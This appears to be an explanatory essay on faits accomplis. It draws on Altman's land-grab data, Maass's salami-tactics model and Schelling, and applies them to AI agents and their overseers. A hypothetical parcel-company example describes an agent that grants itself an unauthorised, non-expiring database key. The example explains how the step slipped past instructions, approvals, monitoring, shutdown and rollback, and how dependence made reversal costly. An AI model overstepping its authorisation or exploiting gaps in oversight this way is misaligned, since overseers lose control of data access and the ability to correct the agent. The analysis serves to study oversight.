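# AI agents presenting overseers with faits accomplis

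## What a fait accompli is and how AI agents are overseen

A fait accompli (French for "accomplished fact") is a limited change that one party makes without another's consent, hoping the other will accept it rather than reverse it. Scholars of international relations use the term mostly for territorial disputes in which one state occupies another's island or border district and waits to see whether the owner will fight to get it back. Political scientists describe a similar move inside governments, where an agency commits to a policy before the legislature above it has had a say. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. It can likewise make changes before its overseers have agreed to them, and the overseers then have to decide whether undoing those changes is worth the trouble.

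### The wallet

The political scientist Dan Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, explains the idea with a robbery. A criminal with a gun meets a wealthy man holding his wallet. The criminal can use brute force, by shooting the man and taking the wallet. He can use coercion, by threatening to shoot unless the man hands it over. Or he can use a fait accompli, by grabbing the wallet and betting that the man will not attack to recover it. Altman gives a territorial example of each: Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 for brute force, Germany's acquisition of the Sudetenland (a border region of Czechoslovakia) in 1938 for coercion, and Russia's seizure of Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 for the fait accompli.

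The robber needs something different from the victim in each case. If he kills the victim, the victim's wishes don't matter. If he threatens the victim, the victim has to hand over the wallet, and will do so only if he believes the threat. If he grabs the wallet, he is counting on the victim to do nothing. The grab therefore works without a credible threat, although Altman points out that credibility still helps the taker keep the gain afterwards.

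In practice, grabbing and threatening can be hard to separate. Jackson (2016), in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, holds that many faits accomplis deliberately avoid any threat while others convey one. For example, a robber who grabs a man's wallet while carrying a visible gun is also threatening him.

### The parts of the definition

Altman defines a fait accompli as "imposing a limited gain without permission" in the hope that the adversary relents. This definition contains four conditions, and how to classify a hard case depends on which of them is missing.

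The change is unilateral: the other side neither agreed to it beforehand nor handed anything over under threat.

The gain must also be limited. A man who has lost only his wallet has good reasons not to chase an armed stranger, because he still has his life and his house, but he would have much less reason to hold back if he were about to lose everything. Altman therefore counts attempts to conquer small parts of a state as faits accomplis and attempts to conquer a whole state as brute force.

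A fait accompli also requires a loss to the other side, which can be a loss of control. Jackson's example of a fait accompli without soldiers is Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956, which took the running of the canal away from a company under British and French control.

The last element is the expectation that the other side will accept the change. Acceptance here only means leaving the change in place, even if a government protests for years and imposes sanctions. The expectation can also be wrong. Jackson notes that Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, probably did not mean to set off an Israeli invasion by nationalising the canal, but Israel invaded.

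Other scholars define the term slightly differently. An article in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, finds little variation among the definitions and compares Altman's with Alexander George's. In George's definition, the actor changes the status quo through a quick, decisive transformation that avoids unwanted retaliation. *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, a doctoral dissertation, defines a fait accompli more loosely as any unilateral revision to the status quo in an ongoing dispute over benefits. This definition omits both the limit on the gain and the expectation of acceptance, so it seems to include many uses of brute force.

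Surprise isn't part of the definition of a fait accompli, although George's word "quick" might suggest it. Surprise helps, since a victim who sees the move coming can try to prevent it, and Altman observes that faits accomplis often exploit it. Jackson sorts faits accomplis into decisive and gradual ones, and includes China's land reclamation in the South China Sea, which its neighbours could watch as it happened. A series of small faits accomplis, each too minor to provoke a strong response, is called salami tactics.

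Every version changes who has to make the next move. The status quo is the state of affairs that continues if nobody acts. Before the grab, it favours the victim, and the robber must act to change it. Afterwards, it favours the robber, and the victim must start a fight or go home without the wallet. *Salami Tactics* (2021) quotes Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing on this change: "The former defender is now the potential challenger."

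In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling explained the advantage through the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance". Before an accident there is often a period when only one party can still prevent the collision, and the law holds that party responsible. Schelling argued that when both sides dread a collision, the advantage often goes to whoever arranges the status quo in their favour and leaves the last clear chance to the other. He illustrated this with a story about the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who remarked that Berlin was not worth a war. When someone reminded him that it was not worth a war to the Soviet Union either, Khrushchev replied, "No, but you are the ones that have to cross a frontier."

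### Three borderline cases

An honest mistake is not a fait accompli. Suppose a patrol misreads its map and camps on the wrong side of a border, and the neighbour loses the use of a field. The change is small and unilateral, but the patrol had no expectation that the neighbour would accept it, because it didn't know it had changed anything. The mistake also fails the definition in *Salami Tactics*, which requires a deliberate alteration of the status quo.

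The neighbour, however, cannot tell from the tents whether the patrol is there by mistake. Schelling described states that test a commitment by "pretending the trespass was inadvertent or unauthorized if one meets resistance". The patrol's next move is therefore better evidence than its explanation. If it leaves when someone shows it the right map, its claim of a mistake is credible. The mistake becomes a fait accompli once its commanders learn of the error and decide to stay, counting on the neighbour to let the matter drop.

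An embezzler who moves small sums out of an employer's account and hopes that nobody will ever compare the books is also acting unilaterally and on a limited scale, and the employer loses money. The expectation of acceptance is missing here for a different reason: people cannot accept a loss they don't know about. *Salami Tactics* places the defining feature of a fait accompli in the confrontation, when the other side faces a changed reality and must choose between living with it and trying to reverse it. Discovery ruins the embezzler, but someone carrying out a fait accompli plans for it and bets that the other side will then accept the change. The strategy is therefore compatible with secrecy beforehand, and with hiding a change until it has become hard to undo, but not with secrecy meant to last forever.

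The subordinate who acts first and apologises later is the closest of these cases to a true fait accompli. Suppose a branch manager signs a lease on a larger office without asking head office, then apologises. The manager acted alone, made a modest commitment, and clearly expected it to stand. It is less clear that head office lost anything. If head office would have agreed, it lost little beyond the chance to decide, and the manager perhaps saved everyone a week. If it would have refused, all the conditions hold, even after the apology, because the manager has admitted to lacking authority but the lease is still in force.

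The case also differs from the territorial ones because head office outranks the manager and can order the lease cancelled without risking a war. It may still decide not to, because it would have to pay the penalty, move the furniture out of the new rooms and get through a month of strained relations with a manager it wants to keep.

### AI agents and their overseers

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes AI agents as systems that pursue complex goals on their own with little human supervision. Experts have not agreed on a single definition, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, but agents commonly share a basic design. A language model plans the steps, written instructions set its role and limits, and a memory carries information from one step to the next. Tools connect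 the model to other systems so it can edit files, update a database or make a payment.

Two agents built on the same model can differ greatly in what they can do. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (the actions its tools and permissions allow) from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal). For example, an agent can damage a database only if it has permission to write to it. An agent that controls a whole computer and browser can do almost anything a person could do on that computer.

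Faits accomplis are much more of a concern with agents than with chatbots. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the reader can discard it and nothing else has changed. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes an agent's errors as operational, in that their effects persist outside the conversation and an early step can limit the corrections available later. To undo such an error, someone has to notice what changed and then restore the earlier state.

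An overseer is a person or body with the right to permit, forbid, stop or undo what an agent does. Most agents have several:

- The user sets the task and is often the only person watching.
- The deploying company decides which of its systems the agent may reach, and answers for the results.
- The developer trains the underlying model and can change or withdraw it. A separate firm may build the agent software around that model.
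- The regulator sets legal duties for the others. In the European Union this means the AI Office and national market surveillance authorities, which enforce the EU's AI Act.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single actor in this chain can ensure that agents are safe. The overseers can also disagree, since a user may approve something that the company forbids. IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

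Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee, intervene in and interrupt a high-risk AI system, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an agent does not necessarily count as high-risk. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Everyday oversight takes place before, during and after an agent's work. Before the work starts, overseers give instructions ("only touch the billing system") and set technical permissions, which determine what the software will let the agent do, whatever its instructions. IMDA prefers permissions where there is a choice, because an agent can misread or lose track of an instruction but cannot call a tool that the system withholds. While the agent works, it may have to send an approval request and wait for a person to say yes. People or other software can monitor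 it for odd behaviour, and someone can shut it down. Afterwards, overseers can check logs of what the agent did and use rollback to restore an earlier saved state. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) oversaw their agents at all these stages, more or less closely depending on risk, trust and time pressure.

None of these can replace the others. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a consent screen at the start does not give people the ability to intervene that Article 14 is meant to ensure. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for confirmation prompts before high-impact actions, and for undo where technically feasible, when an agent's actions are irreversible. For faits accomplis, the most important difference is between shutdown and rollback, because shutdown prevents further actions but does not reverse earlier ones.

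An agent's technical permissions often extend well past its authorisation, which is what an overseer has permitted, expressly or by clear implication. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had participants supervise an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the day's stated goals. In one of the 7, the agent read the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget, which could well be useful but was not authorised by the task. Overreach is any action beyond the agent's authorisation, whatever the reason. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) records a case in which OpenAI's Operator bought a dozen eggs that a journalist had only asked it to find. The term "fait accompli" covers only overreach that relies on the overseer accepting it once it is done.

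### A running example

In a hypothetical case, a parcel company's nightly invoice run starts to fail, and an engineer tells an AI agent to fix the fault in the billing system. The agent finds and corrects the cause, a badly formatted address field. To check the fix, it sets out to compare addresses with the customer database, a separate system that nobody mentioned. Its billing login can issue access keys for that database, a permission left over from an old project. The agent issues itself a key with no expiry date, finishes the check and reports that the invoices are going out again.

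Over the next six weeks, the staff find that the agent is good at looking up customers. They give it refund checks, then delivery notices, and both jobs come to depend on the key. Then an administrator reviewing old keys finds it. Deleting the key would take seconds, but it would stop refunds and notices that afternoon, until somebody built an approved route to the data. The administrator agreed to none of this and now has to choose whether to cause the disruption.

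The company had all the ordinary means of oversight in place. The agent's instructions covered billing and did not mention the database. The technical permissions allowed the key. The company required approval for payments and deletions, but the key involved neither. Its monitoring checked for failed logins, and this login succeeded. The log recorded the key on one line among several hundred. Shutting the agent down now would leave the key working, and rolling the billing system back six weeks would destroy six weeks of invoices without affecting the customer database. A stricter company would have ruled the step out from the beginning. Dayos, an automation firm in one of IMDA's case studies, for example, lets an agent handle password resets by itself but does not let it change permissions.

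The agent overreached. It gained a key without consent, and the company lost some control over who can read its customers' records. The story doesn't show whether the agent expected its overseers to accept this. It may have made an honest mistake about how far its task extended. It may have meant the key to stay hidden for good, like the embezzler's transfers. Or it may have issued the key because overseers tend to leave useful changes alone. This last possibility requires only that the agent would have asked first, or done without the key, if reversal had been likely. It doesn't require anything like a human schemer's state of mind.

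## How often states gain by fait accompli and keep the gain

A party that acts first is betting on how the other side will respond, and states have a long record of making this bet over territory. In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), Altman counted the times since the end of the First World War that one state took land from another, and sorted them by method.

### Counting land grabs

In this count, a land grab is an attempt to conquer a small part of another state. Soldiers move in without permission and intend to stay, so a raid that ends in withdrawal doesn't qualify. In a coerced cession, the owner hands over land in response to a threat. The comparison excludes attempts to conquer a whole state.

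Altman compiled his own data on land grabs and found many more small seizures than earlier researchers had recognised. A manuscript of the study covers 1918 to 2015 and lists 105 land grabs and 12 coerced cessions, a ratio of almost nine to one. The published version runs to 2016 and lists 112 land grabs. These results fit poorly with earlier research, which had mostly studied how states use threats to make each other back down.

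The manuscript also breaks the 105 cases down by what happened next:

| Outcome | Number | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate retaliatory seizures | 28 | 105 land grabs | 27% |
| Initial seizures | 77 | 105 land grabs | 73% |
| Initial seizures that led to war | 28 | 77 initial seizures | 36% |
| Gains still held when the dispute ended | 52 | 105 land grabs | 50% |
| Gains still held after ten years | 50 | somewhat fewer than 105, as later cases are omitted | at least 48% |

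(The number 28 appears twice by coincidence.)

Of the 77 initial land seizures, 28 (36%) led to war, which the state taking the land was presumably hoping to avoid. This rate leaves out retaliatory seizures because they respond to another state's land grab, so they are little evidence of how dangerous it is to go first. Dividing by all 105 cases would give 27% and understate that risk.

A defender can also retaliate by seizing other territory, instead of fighting for the lost land or accepting the loss. Altman gives a hypothetical example from the Senkakus, a group of islands that Japan controls and China claims. If China seized only the largest island, Japan could occupy the smaller ones that were still vacant. Japan would not have recovered the largest island, but China would then have to choose between fighting for the smaller ones and accepting Japan's occupation of them.

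About half of the gains had been lost by the time the dispute ended. The rest seem to have been fairly secure, since the total fell only from 52 to 50 over ten years, and some of that drop may come from the omission of later cases. Defenders who reverse a land grab apparently tend to do so early, before the dispute ends.

### Crimea and the Falklands

In February 2014 soldiers without insignia took over public buildings and airports in Crimea and surrounded Ukrainian bases. Russia annexed the territory in March, gambling that Ukraine would not go to war over it. Ukraine's government had been in office for only a few days when the seizure began. It did not go to war, and within a month it ordered its remaining troops to withdraw. Western governments imposed sanctions and refused to recognise the annexation, but Russia kept the peninsula.

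Argentina's military government made a similar bet in April 1982, when it seized the Falkland Islands from Britain. The islands looked like a good target because they lay about 8,000 miles from Britain, had fewer than 2,000 inhabitants, and had only a small party of marines to defend them. Argentina's leaders expected Britain to protest and then negotiate. Instead, Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands in June, after a war that killed about 900 people.

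Russia and Argentina had both left the defender to make the next move. Ukraine would have had to fight a much stronger army on its own border. Britain had a navy that could reach the Falklands, and its government thought accepting the loss would be humiliating. Argentina knew the distance and the size of the garrison, but it misjudged how much Britain would sacrifice to avoid giving in.

*Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means*, a thesis that uses the Falklands dispute as one of its cases, suggests why governments make such bad bets. It argues that states carry out land grabs with a greater danger of escalation when they have poor information about the adversary and their leaders are at high risk of being overthrown. The Argentine junta fits this description, since it had faced large protests at home only days before the invasion.

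We can't infer from the outcomes alone that Russia calculated well and Argentina badly. If roughly two in three opening moves avoid war, a state that seizes territory carelessly will often avoid it too. Success in Crimea also gave Russia little guidance about what Ukraine would do in other circumstances. Ukraine fought when Russia invaded the whole country in 2022, which counts as brute force in Altman's scheme.

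### Gaps in red lines

Defenders try to prevent faits accomplis by drawing red lines, which are stated limits they threaten to enforce. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) treats a crisis as a contest between a challenger looking for gains it can take by itself and a defender using red lines to prevent them. Altman argues that a challenger can win by finding something valuable that the red lines fail to protect, without having to convince anyone that it is willing to fight. This adds to the more usual view that the side that seems more willing to fight wins.

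He writes that a red line is vulnerable when it is arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable. Each weakness creates a gray area, meaning a case that the line does not clearly cover.

His main example is the Berlin blockade of 1948–49. After the Second World War, the United States, Britain and France each occupied a sector of Berlin, but the city lay inside the Soviet zone of Germany, so supplies for their sectors had to cross it. In June 1948 the western powers introduced a new currency. The Soviet Union had already begun to interfere with traffic to the city, and on 24 June it closed all land and water routes. McCauley writes in *Cold War 1949–1953* that Stalin was confident the western powers would eventually have to leave.

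A line is **arbitrary** if it doesn't fall at an obvious boundary, such as a coastline or the first shot. The other side can go slightly past it without seeming to have done anything very different from the day before. In the months before the full blockade of Berlin, Soviet officials demanded the right to inspect military trains, then held some up, and then closed particular routes. The western powers would have found it hard to explain why any one of these steps, rather than the one before it, was worth a war.

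An imprecise line leaves people unsure where the limit is. The western powers claimed a right of access to Berlin. They had a written agreement on three air corridors, but none that guaranteed access by road or rail. The Soviet Union closed the ground routes and left the air corridors open.

An **incomplete** line leaves open another way to the same result, even though everyone may know exactly where the line is. A Soviet attack on the western garrisons would very probably have started a war, but closing the roads could have driven them out without an attack.

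The blockade was incomplete in the same way. It stopped trains, lorries and barges but not aircraft. According to McCauley, Stalin's advisers had not imagined that the city could be supplied by air, and some officers in the American air force doubted it too. American commanders in Germany wanted to force the land routes open, but the West would then have risked firing first. The airlift shifted that risk to the Soviet Union, which could now stop the supplies only by shooting down aircraft. In *The Berlin Crises*, Vasquez and Owsiak (2025) conclude that the airlift defeated the blockade and that Stalin then ended the crisis. They think the crisis did not become a war largely because neither Stalin nor the American president, Harry Truman, wanted another world war so soon.

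A line is **unverifiable** if the defender cannot detect or prove that it has been crossed. Soviet officials at first blamed the railway's closure on technical faults, and the western powers could not inspect the line to check. The Cuban Missile Crisis, the other case study in Altman's thesis, is a clearer example. In September 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against placing offensive missiles in Cuba. There was little doubt about what he meant, but the Soviet Union shipped the missiles in secret, and American officials had no proof until a spy plane photographed the sites in mid-October.

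*Advancing without Attacking* (Altman 2018) describes the general pattern as working around the other side's red lines while stopping just short of an unambiguous use of force. Defenders can do this too, as the airlift showed. The parcel company's approval rule did not cover access keys, so it was incomplete in the same way as the western position in Berlin.

### Do land grabs aim at gray areas?

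Altman tested part of this theory using his data on land grabs. Two thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted geographical gray areas, which he defined as islands between the main territories of two states and stretches of border whose exact course was ambiguous. He concludes that gray areas make it easier to gain territory without provoking a war, and that faits accomplis are therefore more common there.

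The proportion alone can't establish that gray areas attract land grabs, because islands between two countries and badly marked borders are also the places states are most likely to quarrel about. Testing this would require comparing how often states seize gray areas with how often they seize disputed places that have clear boundaries.

The record for islands better supports the claim about war. Altman counted 36 island grabs between 1918 and 2018, or 28 without repeats, and only the Falklands seizure provoked a war. Since 36% of all initial land grabs led to war, mainland seizures must have led to war considerably more often than that. Some of the difference may come from the sea rather than from doubt about who owned the islands, because small islands are hard to reach and often have nobody on them to fight. The victims also got little outside help, since no third party fired a shot to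 defend one during that century.

### The record up to 2024

Altman extended the analysis in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020). He found that attempts to conquer parts of states declined much less than attempts to conquer whole states, which fell sharply after 1945 and almost stopped after 1975. Other scholars had concluded that conquest in general declined this steeply, and they credited an international norm against taking territory by force. Before 1945, a state that wanted land often started a war and then occupied a large area. More recent challengers have tended to seize a small area and then try to avoid a war.

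States have also become more selective, increasingly targeting territory with few inhabitants and no garrison, which lowers the chance of a fight. An empty post is especially attractive because a state can occupy it without attacking anybody. Altman has warned that China could take islands in the South China Sea while their garrisons are away sheltering from a storm. He often favours tripwires for this reason, meaning small forces whose presence makes a response very likely.

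Seizures of small territories with these features have not declined. Altman infers that states avoid aggression likely to cause a war but are much less reluctant to change borders. If he is right, small violations can continue steadily even when large ones meet a strong response.

His book *Taking Territory* (2026) extends the data to 2024 and covers 175 attempts at conquest since 1918. That total is not comparable with the earlier 112, which counts only land grabs. According to *Dan Altman: Taking Territory*, a 2026 notice from Dartmouth College's Dickey Center, where he once worked, the fait accompli has become the predominant mode of conquest. The book also traces many of the wars since 1945 to miscalculated faits accomplis.

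Long series of seizures are much rarer than single ones. Only a handful of cases in the data look like salami tactics, in which one state repeatedly takes land from the same neighbour in peacetime. They include Germany in the 1930s and several states' occupation of reefs and islets in the Spratly Islands. The evidence on land grabs is therefore mostly about whether a defender accepts one limited loss, and much less about whether it would accept a long series of them.

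### What the data leave out

The data probably leave out some land grabs. If a patrol moves a border post half a mile into empty desert and the neighbour doesn't notice, or decides to keep quiet, historians may have nothing to find. Including such cases would raise the share of gains that lasted and lower the share that led to war, so the figures of 50% and 36% may understate how well the strategy works.

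The data are also biased in the other direction, because governments presumably consider many land grabs and drop the ones that look too dangerous. Half of the attempts in the data failed even though somebody had thought each one worth trying, so a state that seized territory at random would probably fail more often.

Intent is difficult to observe, so researchers usually have to infer that a state expected its neighbour to accept the loss from the fact that soldiers moved in and stayed. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee, 2022) argues that neither the material value of small territories nor their residents' ethnic ties can explain most attempts to seize them since 1945. More often, states seize territory "to be seen seizing it", and the motive may be military officers' desire for a promotion or a political career. Such officers may care more about applause at home than about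 whether the neighbour will accept the loss. Their land grab looks the same in the data as one that a government had carefully planned.

A more serious problem with the comparison to coercion is that the 12 coerced cessions include only threats that worked, while the 105 land grabs include many that the taker soon lost. It would be fairer to compare the 12 cessions with the 52 land grabs that survived the dispute. Those land grabs still outnumber the cessions by more than four to one, even if every cession lasted.

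But the ratio doesn't show which method is more likely to work, because calculating a success rate for threats requires counting the ones that failed. If states made 24 serious demands for territory and 12 succeeded, coercion worked half the time, about as often as land grabs did, and the totals differ only because states tried coercion less. If they made 200 such demands, which Altman's figures also allow, coercion worked 6% of the time.

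## Why a defender accepts a loss it could reverse

Altman's counts show that defenders often let a seizure stand, but not why. Some defenders are too weak to reverse it. Others could take back what they lost but would end up worse off for doing so. In *Salami Tactics*, the political scientist Richard Maass works out when this second case occurs, using a game in which each side makes one decision.

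### A game with two moves

The taker moves first and decides whether to change the status quo. A change has some downside for the taker, but it also shifts some influence from the defender to the taker and may make further gains possible. The defender then accepts the change or retaliates. Maass counts war, economic sanctions and moves against an unrelated interest of the taker as retaliation.

Four quantities settle the defender's decision:

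- *r* is the cost of retaliating.
- *v* is the probability that retaliation reverses the change.
- *i* is the influence the defender has just lost.
- *x* is the further loss it expects if it accepts.

A defender that accepts loses *i* + *x*. A defender that retaliates pays *r* for certain, and still loses *i* + *x* if the attempt fails, which happens with probability 1 − *v*. Accepting is therefore better when *i* + *x* is smaller than *r* + (1 − *v*)(*i* + *x*), and this simplifies to:

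*r* > *v*(*i* + *x*)

In words, the defender should accept when retaliating costs more than the present and future losses it can expect to prevent.

The harm that retaliation does to the taker matters when the taker is deciding whether to act, but it is not part of this condition. Once the change is in place, hurting the taker doesn't benefit the defender unless it also restores what was lost, so a threat to punish may be hard to believe even when the punishment would be severe.

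The probability *v* multiplies everything on the right-hand side, so a defender who thinks reversal is hopeless will accept the loss, no matter how large it is or how much more the defender expects to lose.

The formula also makes the strong assumption that a successful reversal both undoes the present loss and removes the danger of further ones. If the taker would try again, *x* should include only the later losses that the reversal would prevent.

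### Ten small losses

Suppose a neighbour takes ten strips of land, one a year. Each strip is worth 3 to its owner, who can always recover it at a cost of 4. Whether the owner should do so depends on what recovering one strip does to the rest of the series:

| How the owner sees it | Comparison | Decision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each strip is a separate matter | 4 against 3 | Accept every time | 30 |
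| Recovering the first strip would end the series | 4 against 30 | Recover the first strip | 4 |
| Recovering a strip discourages nothing | 40 against 30 for all ten | Accept every time | 30 |

The owner in the first row may be making a serious mistake, since each decision looks sensible by itself but the ten together lose 30. The owner in the last row behaves the same way without making a mistake, so we can't tell from a record of repeated acceptance whether a defender was short-sighted.

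Most real cases fall between these extremes, because a reversal may or may not end the series. Recovering a strip costs the owner 1 more than the strip is worth. At the first strip, the owner still has another 27 at stake, so recovery is worthwhile if it has better than a 1 in 27 chance (about 4%) of stopping the neighbour for good. The chance has to be better than 1 in 15 at the fifth strip and better than 1 in 3 at the ninth. At the tenth, recovery isn't worthwhile because there are no later strips to protect. The owner therefore has the most reason to resist at the beginning, when there is the least evidence that the neighbour will take more.

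Recovering a strip can discourage the neighbour from taking more only if something is uncertain, such as how much the owner minds or how long the series might last. If both sides know all these numbers, they both know that the owner will let the tenth strip go. Recovering the ninth therefore can't protect the tenth, so the owner will let the ninth go too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier strip. When there is uncertainty, the neighbour may learn something from the owner's response.

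### What makes a change safe to make

Maass identifies five conditions under which salami tactics are most attractive. The taker can wait for these conditions, but it can often improve them too.

Takers try to make retaliation difficult and risky for the defender by fortifying what they have taken, threatening to strike back, and declaring the area a core interest. How difficult and risky it is also depends on what tools the defender has. In 1945, French forces occupied a province in northern Italy against their allies' wishes and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. Schelling describes how President Truman avoided a fight by telling the French leader, Charles de Gaulle, that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left. The French depended completely on those supplies, and they left.

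A change can also become harder to reverse, as happened at the parcel company once refunds and delivery notices depended on the access key.

A defender is also more likely to accept a loss if an attempt to reverse it would probably fail. This gives the taker a reason to make changes that can't realistically be undone, and to make them quickly. People who have just lost something tend to keep comparing their situation with what they had before, which inclines them to resist, so the taker wants the changes to be firmly in place before the defender decides what to do.

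The attacker should be able to make the change with little effort. Places that matter little to the defender are good targets, especially if some residents will help.

A defender is more likely to accept a loss if it has little fear of what the taker will do next. A taker can reduce that fear by claiming a respectable motive and a limited aim. Hitler justified the annexation of Austria by appealing to national self-determination, a principle that many of his opponents shared. Such claims can work without convincing everyone, as long as they give people on the defender's side who already favour acceptance an argument for it.

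The fifth condition is that the taker expects the first gain to lead to others, which can justify a move that would hardly be worth the trouble by itself. The taker doesn't need a plan for the whole series. Even a failed attempt can show what the defender cares about.

A larger gain is worth more to the taker but is also more likely to provoke retaliation, so the size of the gain isn't among the five. Rearranging the inequality shows that the defender accepts any loss smaller than *r*/*v* − *x*. If retaliation costs 4 and always works, and the defender fears no later losses, it will accept any loss below 4. If retaliation works only half the time, the limit rises to 8. If retaliation always works but the defender fears 3 in later losses, the limit falls to 1.

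Maass derives the five conditions from a single inequality that combines both sides' decisions: *r* > *v*(*c* + *x* − *g*), where *c* is the taker's cost of acting and *g* is the further gain it hopes for. The inequality holds whenever a taker can expect to get away with a worthwhile move, but it can also hold when the taker can't. For example, if *r* is 4, *v* is 1, *c* is 3, and *x* and *g* are zero, the inequality holds, yet a defender who had just lost something worth 10 would accept a cost of 4 to get it back. The five conditions are therefore better understood as pressures that make the strategy more attractive than as a test of whether it will work.

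A taker that expects retaliation may also go ahead if it values the gain enough and doubts that retaliation will undo it. Maass explains Russia's annexation of Crimea this way. President Vladimir Putin probably expected sanctions, but the annexation secured the naval base at Sevastopol, made it harder for Ukraine to join NATO and raised his approval rating by about 20 points. By the end of 2015, Russia's prime minister put the cost of the sanctions at more than $100 billion. Putin had probably expected them to cost less, since the oil price collapsed only after the annexation.

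According to The National Interest's *South China Sea*, a state's response to a seizure also depends on how valuable the territory is and how many people can see that it is gone. In 1976 Argentina occupied Southern Thule, a remote and uninhabited British island in the South Atlantic, and Britain kept quiet about it. Six years later Britain fought for the Falklands, which were inhabited and too prominent for anyone to overlook their loss.

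### Testing the limit

In the inequality, the defender's costs and fears are known. In practice the taker has to guess them, and a wrong guess can start a war. Schelling explained how a taker can learn them at little risk.

His example is a child whose parent has told him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, which is not quite being "in". When nobody objects, he stands up, and no more of him is wet than before. Then he wades without going deeper. Next he goes a little deeper, pointing out that he keeps coming back. Before long the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight.

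Schelling thought that almost no commitment can be defined in complete detail, and the child is exploiting this. People who guard their rights jealously still settle out of court or overlook a small trespass, because litigation costs more than the trespass did. No government starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over its border. A commitment doesn't operate below some threshold, and usually neither side knows exactly where that threshold is.

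A probe is a small violation that tests what the defender will tolerate. A state stops one convoy on a road that others have a right to use, or sends one aircraft across a border. If the defender objects strongly, the state calls the incident an accident or blames a junior officer. The excuse gives the defender a reason not to react and lets the state withdraw without appearing to give in. If nobody objects, the state does it again, and after enough repetitions it can claim a customary right. Even a failed probe does the state little harm if the excuse is believable.

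Each unanswered probe also makes the defender's commitment look weaker to everyone watching, so the next violation has to be larger to draw a response. Where the limit is arbitrary in Altman's sense, the intruder may never have to take a step big enough to trigger the defender's promised response.

Salami tactics don't always work, though, and Schelling thought that uncertainty could also help the defender. The Soviet Union gradually increased its military presence in Cuba and seems not to have realised that American tolerance had a limit. A defender that can't enforce every detail of a commitment can still gain from a reputation for sometimes reacting when it doesn't have to. In the ten-strip example, if the owner is known to recover a strip occasionally, even at a loss, the neighbour can't be sure that the next one is safe to take.

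### How the United States took Florida

Maass applies his five conditions to the American annexation of Florida between 1810 and 1819. Florida belonged to Spain, and American farmers shipped their goods down rivers that emptied into the Gulf along its coast. President Thomas Jefferson tried and failed to buy Florida, and his successor, James Madison, began to take it in pieces.

In 1810 Madison sent an agent to tell the people of West Florida that the United States would welcome them if they separated from Spain. Rebels captured the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge that September, and a month later Madison annexed the surrounding district, citing the disorder. In March 1812 another agent, George Mathews, gathered 70 Georgians and nine Floridians, who called themselves "Patriots" and seized a border town and an island in East Florida. When Britain protested, Madison disavowed Mathews but told the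 governor of Georgia not to make the Patriots give the land back. Mobile surrendered to American forces in 1813 without a fight.

The largest step came in 1818, under President James Monroe. General Andrew Jackson entered Florida with more than 1,000 men and orders to fight the Seminole people. He captured every remaining Spanish fort except the one at St Augustine. Monroe rebuked him firmly enough to persuade the Spanish negotiator, Luis de Onís, that Jackson had acted on his own. The Secretary of State, John Quincy Adams, then used the captured forts as leverage, warning Onís that without an early agreement "Spain would not have the possession of Florida to give us". Spain ceded the territory in 1819 in return for a fixed border running to the Pacific and a US agreement to pay up to $5 million in private claims against Spain.

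Retaliation would have been ruinous for Spain. It had just come through a civil war, rebels were defeating its forces across South America, and the European powers had agreed in 1818 to give it no military help. Adams increased the pressure by threatening to recognise the new Latin American republics. Spain was also unlikely to reverse the loss, because it held only one fort. The Americans had spent very little on agents, volunteers and one short campaign against garrisons that barely resisted.

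The condition about fear fits less well. American leaders tried to reassure Spain by blaming private adventurers and appealing to self-defence, but failed. The Spanish government called American conduct "Machiavellian" and made a clear, permanent border its main demand, which suggests that it expected to lose more. Spain accepted the loss because it lacked the means to retaliate and had little chance of success if it tried. With *v* close to zero, even a great fear of future losses has almost no effect on the decision.

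Spain was right to worry. Six years after the treaty, Adams, by then president, told his envoy to newly independent Mexico to ask about moving the agreed border further into Texas.

Maass chose Florida because it suited his model, so the case shows how the conditions can work together, not how often they do. The case also became less typical of a fait accompli over time. Baton Rouge was a limited gain that Spain might have contested. By the time Jackson had taken nearly all the forts, Spain's consent mattered much less, and the campaign was close to what Altman calls brute force.

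### Taking instead of bargaining

Jefferson had wanted to buy Florida, and a purchase would have been easier for both sides. If the taker and the defender both foresee that the defender will accept a loss, they should be able to agree on a transfer without the trouble and danger of a seizure. Maass builds on a 2016 model by the political scientist Ahmer Tarar, which gives two reasons why they may not agree.

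One reason is that the defender doesn't know how much the taker would lose in a seizure. Suppose a disputed strip is worth 10 to each side. Most neighbours would lose 8 in seizing it, for a net gain of 2, so an offer of slightly more than 2 would satisfy them. A few would lose only 2 and would want at least 8. Any neighbour can claim to be one of the few, so the defender has little reason to believe the claim. If it thinks four neighbours in five are the ordinary kind, it expects to lose roughly 3.6 on average by offering about 2, counting the times it loses the whole strip, compared with 8 by offering 8. It sensibly makes the low offer, and a neighbour who would lose only 2 seizes the strip.

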